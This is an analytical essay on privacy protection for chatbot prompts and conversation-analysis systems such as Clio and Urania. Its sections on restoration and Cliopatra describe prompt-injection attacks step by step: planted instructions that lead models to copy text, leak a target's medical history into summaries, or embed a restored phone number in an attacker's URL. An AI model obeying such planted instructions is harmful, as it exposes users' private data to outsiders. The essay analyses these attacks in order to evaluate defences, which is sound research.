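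The definition of "neutralised" is also debatable. In one prompt that mentioned Tor, an anonymity network, the gateway changed the project name "OnionAnatomy" to "DarknetMediaAnalysis". Grötzner and Tippe count this as a success, but the new name describes the project more plainly than the old one. Rewriting the same detail more than once can also reveal more. The gateway turned the same Berlin university into "a European technical university" in one prompt and "a German technical university" in another, so a provider that could link the two prompts could apply the narrower description to both.

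The rewriting model has to run on trusted hardware because it sees the original prompt. Grötzner and Tippe found that the small local models they tried in 2025, with up to 12 billion parameters, could not rewrite prompts well enough, so they used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as a stand-in. Their results therefore show what a gateway could do with a strong local model. Open models have improved considerably since then, so the gap has probably narrowed. Rewriting was also slow, taking 14 seconds per prompt on average, compared with 0.03 seconds for Presidio.

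Human reviewers compared the cloud model's answers to the original and rewritten prompts. The gateway's rewriting made 18% of the answers severely worse, compared with 22% for Presidio. On the 25 prompts that Grötzner and Tippe had packed with personal and business details, the gateway made 28% of the answers severely worse, compared with 16% for Presidio. In one prompt, a user asked about an error code in a program called PhotoMaster Pro X. The gateway replaced the program's name with an invented one but kept the code, which was meaningless without the real name, so the model gave generic advice.

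Grötzner and Tippe call this the semantic coupling limit, and argue that privacy and usefulness exclude each other in such tasks. The example is poor, because the name of a commercial program is rarely a secret and the gateway could have left it in. Their career-advice prompts are better examples. One asked for advice that depended on a particular published paper, and hiding the paper would have removed the subject of the question. The gateway left it visible, despite the possible link to the author. Grötzner and Tippe suggest asking the user before a rewrite that would make the prompt useless. That seems sensible, since only the user knows whether the answer is worth the risk.

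### Restoration as a trust boundary

Swapping the real values back into an answer is safe only if an attacker can't control where the placeholders appear. Attackers often have that control, because people paste in documents, emails and web pages that others wrote.

Suppose Nora asks the model to summarise a letter in which the sender has hidden an instruction (prompt injection). The instruction leads the model to put the placeholder for her phone number inside a web address on the sender's server. The number never reached the model or its provider, but the gateway replaces the placeholder in the address with the real number. If Nora clicks the link, or her software loads it automatically as an image, the number goes to the sender. The attack works only if the model puts the placeholder in the address, the gateway restores text inside web addresses, and something then contacts the server.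 Random labels would hardly help, since the model can copy any label in the message.

An outsider can also plant a label. If a pasted document already contains the text [PERSON_1], a gateway that doesn't check for existing labels will replace it with Nora's name, perhaps next to a statement she never made. Sharing a list between users creates another risk. SurrogateShield has an optional document store that uses one list for all conversations, which is harmless on one person's computer. If a company ran the same design for all its staff, an employee who got the model to repeat another person's surrogate could receive that person's real details.

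Strict matching prevents only some of this. PromptGraph restores a placeholder only if its identifier is on the private list and it passes further checks. This stops labels that the model has invented, but a genuine label in a harmful place could still pass. SurrogateShield searches for near matches, so an attacker may need only a rough copy of a surrogate.

A document that a user pastes into a prompt may contain a prompt injection written by someone else. Grötzner and Tippe overlook this when they discount prompt injection on the grounds that users have no reason to attack their own gateway. They report that their gateway kept masking secrets when a prompt told it to ignore its instructions, but that result concerns the outgoing message, not the restored answer.

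The threats Ma, Wu and Yan (2026) consider in *BodhiPromptShield* include an attacker who tries to trigger unsafe restoration. They study agents, which copy text into searches, memory and calls to other software. When their gateway restored values while the agent was still planning, 51.0% of the protected values were readable in the text it released to the rest of the system. When it waited until an authorised final step, 1.6% were. Waiting lowered helpfulness by 0.11 points on a three-point scale. These figures show how restored values spread in ordinary use, not under attack. Ma and colleagues also ran probes designed to trigger restoration, and rate their evidence on this threat as only partial.

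The other gateway studies measured whether restoration fails by accident, not whether an outsider can abuse it. The attack through Nora's letter is therefore inferred from how gateways work and wasn't measured in those studies. As simple precautions, a gateway can rename anything in an incoming document that looks like one of its own labels, keep a separate list for each conversation, and restore values only in plain text shown to the user. The last rule needs exceptions, because an agent that emails the insurer for Nora needs the real address. In that case the gateway has to check where the restored text is going before it lets the agent send it.

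## Planting text in a system that summarises private conversations

The hidden instruction in Nora's letter could work because a language model receives its instructions and the material it should process as one text. A developer who builds a redactor from a prompted model writes an instruction such as "summarise this conversation and leave out personal details", adds the conversation, and sends both to the model together. Markers can show where the conversation begins and ends, but they are also text. The model is trained to follow the developer's instruction and treat the rest as material, and it usually does, but it may also follow a sentence in the conversation that looks like an instruction. A regex can't make this mistake because it only compares characters with a pattern.

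Prompt injection can also happen by accident. Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, call this "benign prompt injection". Suppose Nora asks a chatbot to polish a letter but leave the name Tillbrook exactly as she spelled it. When a redactor later processes the conversation, its model may apply her request to its own task and leave the name unredacted.

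Pham and colleagues collected more than 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, mineral, bacterium or syndrome, such as the surname Adomite and the mineral adamite. They put the names into two-sentence texts where each could refer to a person or a thing. Across 12 language models, recall on these names was 20% to 40% lower than on common American first names. In a test of Clio, Anthropic's system for summarising conversations, adding instruction-like requests to the texts could quadruple the leak rate of the ambiguous names.

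### Clio's four stages

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how the system turns private conversations into statistics about how people use Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. It works in four stages:

1. **Extract.** A small model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user asked for, in a sentence or two. Its instructions tell it to omit personal details.
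2. **Cluster.** Software converts each description into an embedding and groups the descriptions whose embeddings are closest. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts.
3. **Summarise.** A larger model reads a sample of the descriptions in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short summary, again with instructions to leave out private information.
4. **Audit.** A model rates each summary for privacy on a scale from 1 to 5, and Clio removes the ones that fail.

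If Nora asks Claude about her hand, the first stage might produce the description "the user asked how to treat a burn", which would join many similar ones.

Tamkin and colleagues give no mathematical guarantee of privacy because they found formal methods hard to apply to free text. They rely instead on the combined layers, which they tested on 5,000 conversations. Using a model as the judge, they found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, about 1.5% of the descriptions, and none of the final summaries. They concluded that the layers reduce errors to "undetectable levels" in their internal tests. Anthropic tells its users that testing has validated that Clio's outputs "contain no identifiable private information".

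That is more than the test can support. The judge was a prompted model, like the one in the audit stage, so the test could not count any kind of leak that such a model fails to recognise. There were also few summaries. Tamkin and colleagues assume 100 conversations per cluster in their cost estimate, which would make about 50 clusters from 5,000 conversations. By the formula used above for Jathanna's gateway, finding no leaks in 50 clusters is compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 6%.

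Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge two remaining privacy risks. The same detail might slip through several layers of protection if they fail for the same reason, and an accurate summary might expose something about a whole community. The researchers don't consider a user who writes conversations to expose somebody else. Their privacy claims also don't cover safety investigations, in which Anthropic runs Clio without the minimum cluster sizes or the audit, and a few authorised employees can link the results to individual accounts.

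### Filling a cluster from outside

The minimum cluster size is meant to ensure that every summary covers many people, but an attacker can supply most of the conversations in a cluster. Suppose the minimum is 50, and a colleague of Nora's wants to know what illnesses she has. The colleague knows her age and that she burned her hand, and plants 49 conversations about a woman of that age with a burned hand. If the description of Nora's own conversation joins them, the cluster reaches 50 and Clio summarises it; otherwise Clio discards it.

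To everyone else, the summary appears to describe 50 people. But the colleague wrote 49 of the conversations, so anything in the summary that was not in those 49 must have come from the remaining one. If Clio also requires 50 different accounts, the colleague needs 49 of them, which is inconvenient but possible. Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to find networks of automated accounts abusing Claude.

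Attackers were adding their own data to privacy systems long before language models existed. Some anonymous email systems wait until they have *n* messages before sending them on in random order, so that an observer can't match senders with recipients. An attacker who sends *n*−1 of the messages can pick out the remaining one. In *Research highlight*, a post about the attack on Clio, a privacy consultant who blogs as Ted points out that researchers have also known for decades that an attacker who can add records can defeat *k*-anonymity.

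A minimum count can fail even without planted text if an attacker can work out a hidden figure by subtraction. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations, with published figures of 70% at "low" frustration and 29% at "medium". The software hides the third category, "high", because it is too small, but an attacker can infer that it contains the one remaining conversation.

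An attacker who has filled a Clio cluster must also get the summarising model to include a detail from a single conversation. A summary normally describes what most conversations in a cluster have in common, so it would leave out one person's diabetes if the other 49 conversations didn't mention it.

### How Cliopatra gets through each layer

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, March 2026, later revised) combines planted conversations with prompt injection to attack a system that summarises private conversations. Each planted conversation contains parts that take effect at different stages.

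The outermost part of the planted text is an instruction that leads the extracting model to copy the attacker's text into its description instead of paraphrasing it. The copied text states what the attacker already knows about the target, such as age, sex and a symptom, so its embedding is close to that of the target's own description and the two are likely to fall into the same cluster. It also contains a second instruction, which takes effect only when the summarising model reads it. This instruction is to give the medical history that appears among the descriptions, and only the target's description contains one.

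The basic version of the attack needs no extra step to get past the auditing model, because the summary contains no name or address and reads like an ordinary medical question.

The attacker then searches the published summaries for the known details and checks whether the matching summary names a disease. If no summary matches, the attacker can guess from the symptoms or give no answer. Giving no answer is often better, because the remaining answers are then almost all correct.

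### What the attack recovered

Annamalai and colleagues tested their own copy of Clio, built from its published prompts, rather than the live system. For each of 100 invented patients, they mixed one invented medical conversation and the planted conversations with 1,000 real chatbot conversations from WildChat, a public collection. The attacker knew each patient's age, sex and one symptom, and had a list of 47 possible diseases. From those facts alone, Claude Sonnet 4.5 guessed the right disease for 22% of the patients.

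The researchers ran the copy with four model families. The table gives the percentage of patients for whom the planted conversations joined the right cluster, for whom the attacker named the right disease (guessing where necessary), and for whom the attacker could read a disease directly from a summary. The last column shows how many of those direct readings were correct.

| Models running the copy | Joined the patient's cluster | Right disease, with guesses | Disease read from a summary | Readings that were correct |
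|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 89 | 81 | 65 | 98.4 |
| Gemma 3 | 46 | 44 | 19 | 100 |
| Llama 3 | 52 | 42 | 20 | 100 |
| Claude | 43 | 39 | 17 | 100 |

According to the abstract, the attack extracts medical histories with nearly 100% precision "in up to 65% of cases". The 65% figure comes from Qwen models, which Clio's prompts were not designed for. With Claude, the model family Anthropic uses, it was 17%. The 17 readings were all correct, but by the same reasoning as before, 17 correct answers are compatible with a true precision as low as 84%.

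The 39% for Claude is harder to interpret because it includes lucky guesses, and the attack's advantage over guessing depends on how good the guesses are. When Annamalai and colleagues gave the guessing model one worked example per disease, it got 36% right without seeing any summaries. A version of the attack that used a plain text search and fell back on those better guesses got 44%, so the advantage fell from 12 points to 8. The direct readings are better evidence of a leak because an attacker can rely on them.

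Most of the leakage happened in the first stage. The descriptions written by Claude 3 Haiku still contained the patient's disease in 49% of cases and the age in 22%, although the model had been instructed to omit personal details. Claude 3 Haiku dates from early 2024, and Tamkin and colleagues had planned to move Clio to newer models as they appeared. Those may redact better or resist planted instructions more reliably, but Annamalai and colleagues didn't test any newer Anthropic model for extraction.

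They also tried the attack on requests to build an app that each contained a company's name and a secret access key. The attacker, who knew the company and the type of app, recovered the key in 56 of 100 cases. The invented users had asked the chatbot to reproduce the name and key exactly, which may have helped the key survive redaction, as Nora's request about her surname might. People do write such requests, but the test gives little evidence about users who don't.

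### Why the auditor passed the leaks

The main tests left out Clio's audit, and Annamalai and colleagues examined it separately. They collected 163 summaries from which an attacker who knew five symptoms could confidently read the disease. A model from the same family and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each rated every summary. Neither flagged any, and more than half received the top score for privacy.

The ratings are defensible based on the text alone. A summary about a 47-year-old man with a cough and a history of lung cancer could fit thousands of men, which Clio's scale treats as acceptable. But the auditing model has no way to detect that one outsider wrote all but one of the conversations behind the summary, and a better model with the same information would have the same problem. An audit that also checked where a cluster's conversations came from, and whether they were suspiciously alike, would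 be more likely to catch the attack.

Annamalai and colleagues anticipated some of these checks. They varied the wording of the planted conversations to get past software that removes duplicates, although Clio had no such software. In a stealthier version, the summary looked like a harmless request on another subject that included the name of the disease. With Claude models, the share of summaries that mentioned the patient's age, sex or symptoms fell from 100% to about 15%, while the attacker could still read the disease for 25% of patients, compared with 26% before. The study had no human reviewers, so it is unclear how many of these summaries a careful person would have noticed.

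### From a thousand conversations to millions

The attack gets much weaker as the number of conversations grows, and a real analysis covers far more than 1,000. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the share of patients whose disease the attacker could read fell from 26% with 1,000 conversations to 8% with 10,000 and 2% with 100,000. In the larger sets, there were more conversations the planted ones could be grouped with, and they ended up in the patient's cluster less often.

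Annamalai and colleagues emphasise that the readings were still 100% correct at the largest size, compared with 53% for guesses from the symptoms. But that 100% is based on two patients (2% of 100), too few to establish how precise the readings are. The researchers argue, reasonably, that a privacy system should protect everyone and that even a few leaks are serious if they are certain.

Sampling is a bigger obstacle to an attacker who wants to expose one particular person. Suppose a study uses one in every 100 conversations from the period it covers. The attacker would have to plant about 4,900 conversations to get 49 into the sample, give or take about seven. Nora's own conversation would still have only a one in 100 chance of being included, however many the attacker planted. If she had a 2% chance of being exposed once it was included, her overall chance would be one in 5,000. An attacker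 who would accept any victim could have a higher chance of success, but Annamalai and colleagues tested only one target at a time.

Planting extra conversations as a precaution can make the target's description less likely to reach the summarising model. In the researchers' copy of the system, the model reads 50 descriptions from each cluster, so with 1,000 planted conversations it receives the target's description only about 5% of the time.

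The tests also make the attack easier because the target is always in the data. In a large sample, the fiftieth conversation might come from a stranger of the same age with the same complaint, and the attacker would attribute the stranger's disease to Nora. As with linkage, precision depends on how often the target is in the data. The invented patients' conversations were also unusually informative, because the prompt that generated them required each one to state the patient's age, sex, symptoms and medical history. Many real users leave some of these out.

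None of this is a reason to think the attack is impossible. Ted accepts that Clio's restricted outputs and sampling probably reduced the practical risk, but objects that the 2024 paper did not rely on either. The paper presented the design as protective in itself, so a reader could assume that it would stay safe if Anthropic gave more people access to the results.

### Anthropic opens the system

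In August 2026, Anthropic described a pilot in which research groups at Stanford and Oxford and the AI evaluator METR ran their own studies through Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The researchers never saw the conversations, but Anthropic published the cluster summaries. This weakens the objection that an outsider could not read the system's output.

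Annamalai and colleagues had reported their attack to Anthropic, which questioned how feasible it was but acknowledged the general risk. The company said it was exploring access restrictions and better filters in the extraction and summary stages. Anthropic's staff read every cluster summary before the company released the pilot data.

In the appendix, Anthropic calls planting conversations possible, but "so difficult that it is far out of proportion to the reward". An outsider would not know the researchers' question, and would learn the period studied only after it had ended. The planted conversations would then have to be sampled, form a large enough cluster and pass automatic and human review.

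These are good reasons to doubt that an ordinary outsider would succeed, but they apply less well to someone who knows the study's design, as Annamalai and colleagues point out. Anthropic also considers a malicious researcher, and says its staff review every study design and try it on public data first. That check would catch a suspicious question, but not a researcher who proposes a harmless one and then plants conversations or tells a friend when to plant them.

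Anthropic also commissioned a test from privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with more on offer. They could not identify any user, although they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project by its distinctive wording. The test gives useful evidence about the published summaries but almost no evidence about Cliopatra, because Anthropic had already collected the conversations when the testers started, so they could not plant any. A more informative test would let the testers plant conversations during a real study and try to expose volunteers who had agreed to be targets.

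In response to the Imperial result, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially. This would also hinder a planting attack, though perhaps less than it seems. With a minimum of 500, the attacker would have to plant 499 conversations instead of 49. If the summarising model still reads only 50 descriptions, the target's would be among them only one time in ten. If the sample grows with the minimum, the only added burden on the attacker is planting more conversations. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), published in October, reports another analysis of 250,000 conversations, so the system remains in regular use.

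Annamalai and colleagues outline how planted conversations might affect similar systems built by Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but did not test those systems. OpenAI's version sorts conversations into fixed categories and publishes only results that combine at least 100 users. An attacker could still supply 99 of those users, but would learn at most which category the remaining person fell into, because the system produces no free-text summary into which a model could copy a disease.

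### Limiting what one conversation can change

Differential privacy deals with the problem without trying to recognise planted text. It requires that the output be almost as likely without any particular person's record as with it. Let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ in one record, *M* a randomised procedure, and *S* any set of possible outputs. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all such pairs and all *S*,

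Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ.

A small ε means strong privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for cases that exceed the limit. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an output that would appear 1% of the time without Nora's conversation can appear at most 2.7% of the time with it. The inequality must hold for every dataset, including one in which an attacker wrote all the other records, so it still holds with the 49 planted conversations.

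Procedures usually meet the condition by adding random noise. Suppose software counts the conversations in a cluster that mention diabetes, and the true count is 1 if Nora's is there and 0 if it isn't. The software adds noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides, with a typical size of 1/ε. At ε = 1, the published number exceeds one half about 70% of the time when Nora's conversation is there and 30% of the time when it isn't, so the attacker learns something but can't be sure. At ε = 25, the noise would be so small that the number would almost always reveal whether her conversation was there.

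Urania, a system by Google researchers described in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025), applies this idea to chatbot conversations. It first groups the conversations with a clustering method that adds noise, so that no single conversation can move a cluster's centre much. It then picks up to five keywords per conversation, counts them within each cluster and adds noise to the counts, so that mostly the keywords shared by many conversations survive. Finally, a language model writes a summary from the surviving keywords alone.

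The last stage needs no protection of its own, because processing an output that is already differentially private can't weaken the guarantee. The ε values of the earlier stages add up, so if the clustering and the counting each satisfied the condition with ε = 1, together they would satisfy it with ε = 2.

An injected instruction can't make the summarising model reveal a conversation it never receives, but a rare keyword can still get through the noise, and how often it does depends on ε. Knop and Liu's claim that the design makes it impossible for the language model to reveal sensitive data, for example through prompt injection, is therefore too strong.

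### Cliopatra against Urania

Annamalai and colleagues ran their attack on a simplified version of Urania at two settings. The table shows what percentage of the attacker's confident answers were correct.

| Models | Clio | Urania, ε = 50 | Urania, ε = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 100 | 100 | 51 |
| Gemma 3 | 100 | 71 | 15 |
| Llama 3 | 100 | 58 | 35 |
| Claude | 100 | 65 | 48 |

At ε = 25, the noise often made a summary mention a disease that nobody in the cluster had mentioned, so an attacker who saw "diabetes" could no longer trust it. With Claude models, the attacker was right 48% of the time, about as often as by guessing the disease from five symptoms. At ε = 50 the noise was smaller, and the attack worked as reliably on the Qwen version as on Clio.

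Both settings give far weaker privacy than users of differential privacy normally choose. At ε = 25, the inequality allows one conversation to make an output about 72 billion times more likely, so it guarantees almost nothing. The protection shown in the table came from the noise Urania actually added, which was larger than the simple example suggests because Urania divides ε between stages and each conversation contributes several keywords. Another attack might extract more from the same output. Annamalai and colleagues chose these settings to compare Urania with Clio's auditor, and don't recommend them.

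The version of Urania tested in Cliopatra kept even the smallest clusters and replaced the written summaries with lists of keywords, which probably made the attack easier. Peter Kairouz of Google worked on both Cliopatra and Urania, so the comparison comes from an interested party, but the result is in the direction the mathematics predicts.

Google's own privacy test used a weaker attack, which only tried to tell whether a particular conversation was in the data. The attack's score can be read as the chance that it ranks a dataset containing the conversation above one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. It scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against a simplified imitation of Clio. The Clio-like system would look nearly safe by this measure, but the score is an average over ordinary conversations, so it shows little about the risk from an attacker who plants text to expose one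 of them.

The noise makes the results less useful. Knop and Liu report that summaries covered fewer topics as ε shrank, because clustering produced fewer and less precise groups. Language model judges still preferred Urania's summaries in up to 70% of comparisons, perhaps because summaries built from common keywords are short and focused. But the noise tends to hide unusual uses, and Clio was designed to find uses of Claude that nobody had thought to look for. In a June 2026 talk for Google, *A DP Framework for Gaining Insights into AI Chatbot Use*, Pravilov (2026) still listed limitations and operational challenges among the topics.

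Urania's guarantee also covers each conversation separately. If Nora mentions her diabetes in ten conversations, her overall guarantee is up to ten times weaker, with 10ε in place of ε. A system could limit how many conversations it takes from each user, but it would then have less data.

Ted insists only that a company explain why its system can do without differential privacy. In its appendix, Anthropic gives part of that explanation for the pilot, arguing that planting text is impractical. Publishing noisier summaries need not affect the search for abuse, because Anthropic already runs its safety investigations separately, with two of Clio's four privacy layers switched off.

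## Measuring the risk left after redaction

Differential privacy limits in advance what an attacker can learn from an output. Ordinary redactors set no such limit, so their users have to measure the remaining risk. Most rely on recall, but a redactor that exposes a patient can have the same recall as one that protects her.

Suppose a clinic's notes contain ten personal details about each patient, and two redactors each remove nine of them, a recall of 90%. One leaves the patient's sex and the other leaves her full date of birth. If the clinic serves a town of 20,000 people, knowing her sex narrows the search to about 10,000 of them. But a span of about 80 birth years contains roughly 29,200 possible dates of birth, more than the town has residents, so about half the time nobody else in town shares hers.

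### Recall against human markings

The main standard before 2026 was *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (Pilán, Lison and colleagues, 2022), a set of 1,268 European Court of Human Rights judgments with the personal details marked by hand. Annotators received the name of the person to protect in each judgment and marked details as direct identifiers, indirect identifiers or safe to leave visible. They assumed that an attacker could know anything on the web except the judgment itself. They excluded the judgment because the court publishes it, so anyone could undo the redaction by searching for a phrase. Of 155,006 marked mentions, 4.4% were direct identifiers, 63% were indirect identifiers, and the annotators left the rest visible.

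In this benchmark, a detail counts as protected only if the redactor hides every mention of it in the document. The benchmark also reports recall separately for direct and indirect identifiers, because a tool's ordinary recall can be much higher than its recall on direct identifiers. Presidio's ordinary recall was 71%, but it fully hid only 46% of the direct identifiers because it missed every case number, and a case number directly identifies the applicant. A general-purpose entity recogniser hid 94% of the direct identifiers, partly because its category for plain numbers happened to cover case numbers, but more than half of what it hid was harmless.

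Pilán and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on some of the judgments. It did much better on the others, hiding all the direct identifiers and 92% of the indirect ones.

The annotators did not always agree on what to hide. Pilán and colleagues kept each annotator's choices instead of settling on one answer, because hiding either a person's job or their town may be enough to protect them. The recall figures therefore measure how well a redactor matches the annotators' choices, not what an attacker could do with the remaining text.

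Recall figures from different studies are also hard to compare, because studies differ in what they count. *Morpheus* (2026), an evaluation of a redactor for Greek clinical notes, discusses an earlier test in which a Llama model removed 99.2% of the identifying characters from 250 German clinical letters. That test counted only the patient's name, date of birth, identity number and address. Of the 271 details that remained in the Greek notes, 254 were dates of care or identifiers of institutions, which the German test would not have counted.

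Papers also differ in what they mean by "privacy". *How do we measure privacy in text?* (Ren, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 47 papers that report privacy metrics for text and found that they used six different notions of privacy.

### How RAT-Bench works

RAT-Bench, which Krčo and colleagues released in February 2026, replaces the comparison with human markings by an attack. A test has five steps:

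1. **Profile.** The researchers draw a person from a public sample of US census records, which has nine usable indirect identifiers, including state, date of birth, occupation and marital status. They pick five at random and keep the person only if those five would almost certainly single them out. They then invent direct identifiers to match, such as a first name typical of the person's sex and birth year.
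2. **Text.** GPT-4.1 writes a conversation with a doctor, a chatbot or someone in an online meeting. It has to work in the five indirect identifiers and, in most versions, one direct identifier.
3. **Redaction.** The tool under test processes the conversation.
4. **Attack.** Another copy of GPT-4.1 reads the result and guesses each of the person's details.
5. **Score.** Software compares the guesses with the profile and converts the correct ones into a risk between 0 and 1.

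The texts come in three levels of difficulty. A person might say "I am divorced" in the standard version and "I'm not married any more" in the unusual one. In the implied version, the person only mentions that things changed after a split. The implied texts contain no direct identifiers, such as phone numbers, because people rarely hint at them.

### From recovered details to a risk score

The score is 1 if the attacker recovers any direct identifier. Otherwise it is the probability that a match based on the recovered indirect identifiers would be correct. The formula comes from *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019), which responds to a common defence of data releases, that nobody can be sure of a match when the dataset covers only part of the population.

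If two other people share the recovered details, an attacker who picks one of the three has a one in three chance of being right. In general, the chance is 1/(*k*+1) when *k* other people share the details. The attacker doesn't know *k*, so the formula averages over its possible values. Let *n* be the size of the population and *p* the probability that a random person has these details. Then the probability of a correct match is

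κ = (1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*) / (*np*).

For the clinic's town, *n* is 20,000. If only the sex is left in the text, *p* is 1/2 and κ is 0.0001. If only the date of birth is left, *p* is 1/29,200 and κ is 0.72. The two redactors have equal recall, but the risks they leave differ by a factor of about 7,000.

RAT-Bench uses the whole US population, so a person needs more revealing details to stand out. Suppose the attacker recovers a woman's sex, date of birth and state, which has a million residents. About 1,000,000/(2 × 29,200), or 17 people, would fit, and κ is 0.06. If the attacker also learns that she has a job held by one person in 100, the expected number falls to 0.17 and κ rises to 0.92.

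A score above 0.2 counts as re-identification, which matches the benchmark's threshold of five people. Krčo and colleagues call this cutoff lenient because some guidance sets the acceptable risk at 5%.

The example treats the details as independent, but real ones are not. A 30-year-old woman who runs a company is easier to single out than a 50-year-old man who does. Rocher and colleagues therefore estimate *p* with a statistical model of how such details occur together. They trained it on 1% samples of US census data and tested it on other records. Among the people it rated more than 95% likely to be unique, about 5% were not unique. They also applied the formula to Sweeney's match between a Massachusetts politician's hospital record and the voter list. They estimated a 77% chance that the match was correct, which would have risen to 99.8% if the record had also given his number of children.

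### What the redactors left behind

The main test used 100 profiles and 12 tools. For six of the tools, the table shows the percentage of people the attacker could still re-identify.

| Tool | Standard form | Unusual form | Implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No redaction | 100 | 98 | 32 |
| Azure | 22 | 33 | 21 |
| Presidio | 41 | 77 | 30 |
| Textwash | 39 | 55 | 32 |
| Scrubadub | 37 | 89 | 29 |
| GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's redaction prompt | 26 | 58 | 19 |
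| Llama 3.1 8B with the same prompt | 37 | 72 | 21 |
| Average of all 12 tools | 44 | 69 | 28 |

Azure's commercial redactor left the lowest risk for explicitly stated details, but it also hid many harmless words. It removed "patient" from medical conversations and turned "None for me" into "N*** for me", apparently because it read the "one" in "None" as a number. GPT-4.1 hid much less harmless text but missed some details written in unusual forms, such as a phone number spelled out in words.

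When details were written in their standard form, most of the remaining risk came from indirect identifiers, because the tools usually hid the name or number but left the occupation or marital status. With unusual forms, Presidio and similar tools mostly failed on the direct identifiers. Even when texts contained no direct identifiers but plainly stated nine indirect ones, 60% of the people described were still re-identifiable after Presidio had processed the texts.

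For implied details, the tools reduced the average risk only from 32% to 28%. The starting figure is low because the attacker often failed to work out the details, and a better attacker would probably raise it. One entity recogniser left a risk of 37%, higher than with no redaction, but with 100 profiles, chance alone can move a single tool's result by several points.

Changing the prompt made a large difference to the risk left by the same model. In a smaller test on 50 texts, Krčo and colleagues added all fifteen kinds of identifier to GPT-4.1's prompt. The risk fell from 30% to 14% for standard forms and from 56% to 42% for unusual ones. With the prompt that Clio uses to summarise conversations, it fell to 4% for both. But that prompt produces a two-sentence summary, which discards most of the text, so it works only for people who don't need the original wording.

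The researchers also wrote 50 conversations each in Spanish and Simplified Chinese, with details in standard form. After Presidio, 88% of people in the Spanish texts and 86% in the Chinese ones were re-identifiable, against 48% for English. Presidio needs a separate entity model for each language, and the Spanish and Chinese models are weaker than the English one. Azure and GPT-4.1 did about equally well in all three languages. *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI*, which extends the benchmark to Malaysia with local census data and identity formats, also found that language models were the best redactors. The two it tested reduced the risk for explicitly stated details to between 23% and 29% in Malaysian English and Bahasa Malaysia.

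### A rewriter that knows the exam questions

In the main tests, a method designed by Staab and colleagues had the lowest risk for standard forms. It uses one model to repeatedly rewrite the passages that let another infer a person's details. The method needs a list of the details to protect, which Krčo and colleagues varied. The table shows the percentage of people still re-identifiable.

| List given to the rewriter | Standard form | Unusual form | Implied |
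|---|---|---|---|
| The exact 15 kinds of detail in the benchmark | 2 | 18 | 18 |
| The same 15 and ten others | 8 | 18 | 10 |
| Five of the 15, chosen at random | 44 | 64 | 22 |
| Presidio's list | 56 | 84 | 26 |

With the exact list, the rewriter almost eliminated the risk for standard forms. With Presidio's list, which was not written for this benchmark, it did worse than Presidio itself, despite running a large model several times. The 2% result therefore applies to a user who knows in advance which facts an attacker will use. A hospital can put patients' ages and jobs on its list, but it would also have to anticipate the foundry fire. A longer list did little harm, so including extra categories seems sensible.

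### How far to trust the scores

The attacker in RAT-Bench is GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025 that newer ones surpass. Krčo and colleagues tried GPT-5, but it often refused to guess people's attributes. An attacker could use a different model, though, and AgentDoxx shows that current open-weight models can already find names on the web. The rates would probably be higher with a current attacker. The redactors are just as old, however, so the benchmark doesn't show whether attackers are improving faster than redactors.

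Other choices push the rates up. Every profile belongs to someone whom five facts would single out, so the results describe people at high risk, not average Americans. The rule for direct identifiers also gives a recovered name a score of 1 every time, even when hundreds of people share the name and nothing else in the text tells them apart.

The score also doesn't measure how hard it is to find the person's name. A κ of 0.92 means that the details fit hardly anyone else, but no public register lists every American's birth date, occupation and marital status. An attacker without such data would still have to search for the person, as the agents in the interview studies did. The 44% therefore measures how often a text still describes one person closely enough to single them out, which is necessary but not sufficient for naming them.

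Census columns also limit the score, since the census would put bell-founding in a broad occupation group. *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026) describes a method called BRANCH that works on free text. A language model picks out the details for which population statistics might exist, decides which of them depend on others, and estimates each probability from what it learned in training. Multiplying these probabilities together and by the population size gives the expected number of people who match. For Nora, the model might estimate how many people live in Dunmarrow, what share of them cast bells, and what share of bell-founders are women. BRANCH is more flexible, but it relies on guesses about rare groups, for which the model had the least training data. It would probably leave out the fire, because nobody keeps statistics on who was in it.

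### Everyone else in the text

Nora's letter to the insurer also names her supervisor, but most benchmarks, including RAT-Bench, test protection for only one person per text. *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, SPIA, that covers everyone a text mentions. Its 675 documents (144 judgments from the Text Anonymization Benchmark and 531 synthetic online posts) mention 1,712 people.

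Claude Sonnet 4.5 acts as the attacker. It lists the people it can distinguish in a redacted text and guesses up to 15 kinds of detail about each, such as passport number, sex and occupation. A correct guess scores 1, and a partly correct one, such as naming the state instead of the city, scores 0.5. The protection rate is the share of the original details that the attacker fails to recover.

If the attacker recovers two of Nora's six details and both of her supervisor's two, four of the eight are still safe, so the collective protection rate is 50%. A second rate averages the rates for each person, so that a person with few details counts as much as one with many. Nora's rate is 67% and her supervisor's is 0%, so the average is 33%.

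The model that Pilán and colleagues fine-tuned masked 94% of the marked words and 99.7% of the direct identifiers in the court judgments, but its collective protection rate was only 33%. The attacker could still work out about two-thirds of the recorded details from the surrounding text. GPT-4.1, with a prompt that lists categories to remove, reached 67%, but it made the text somewhat less readable and lost some of its meaning. A Gemma model that paraphrased the judgments had the highest rate, 68%, but damaged the text much more.

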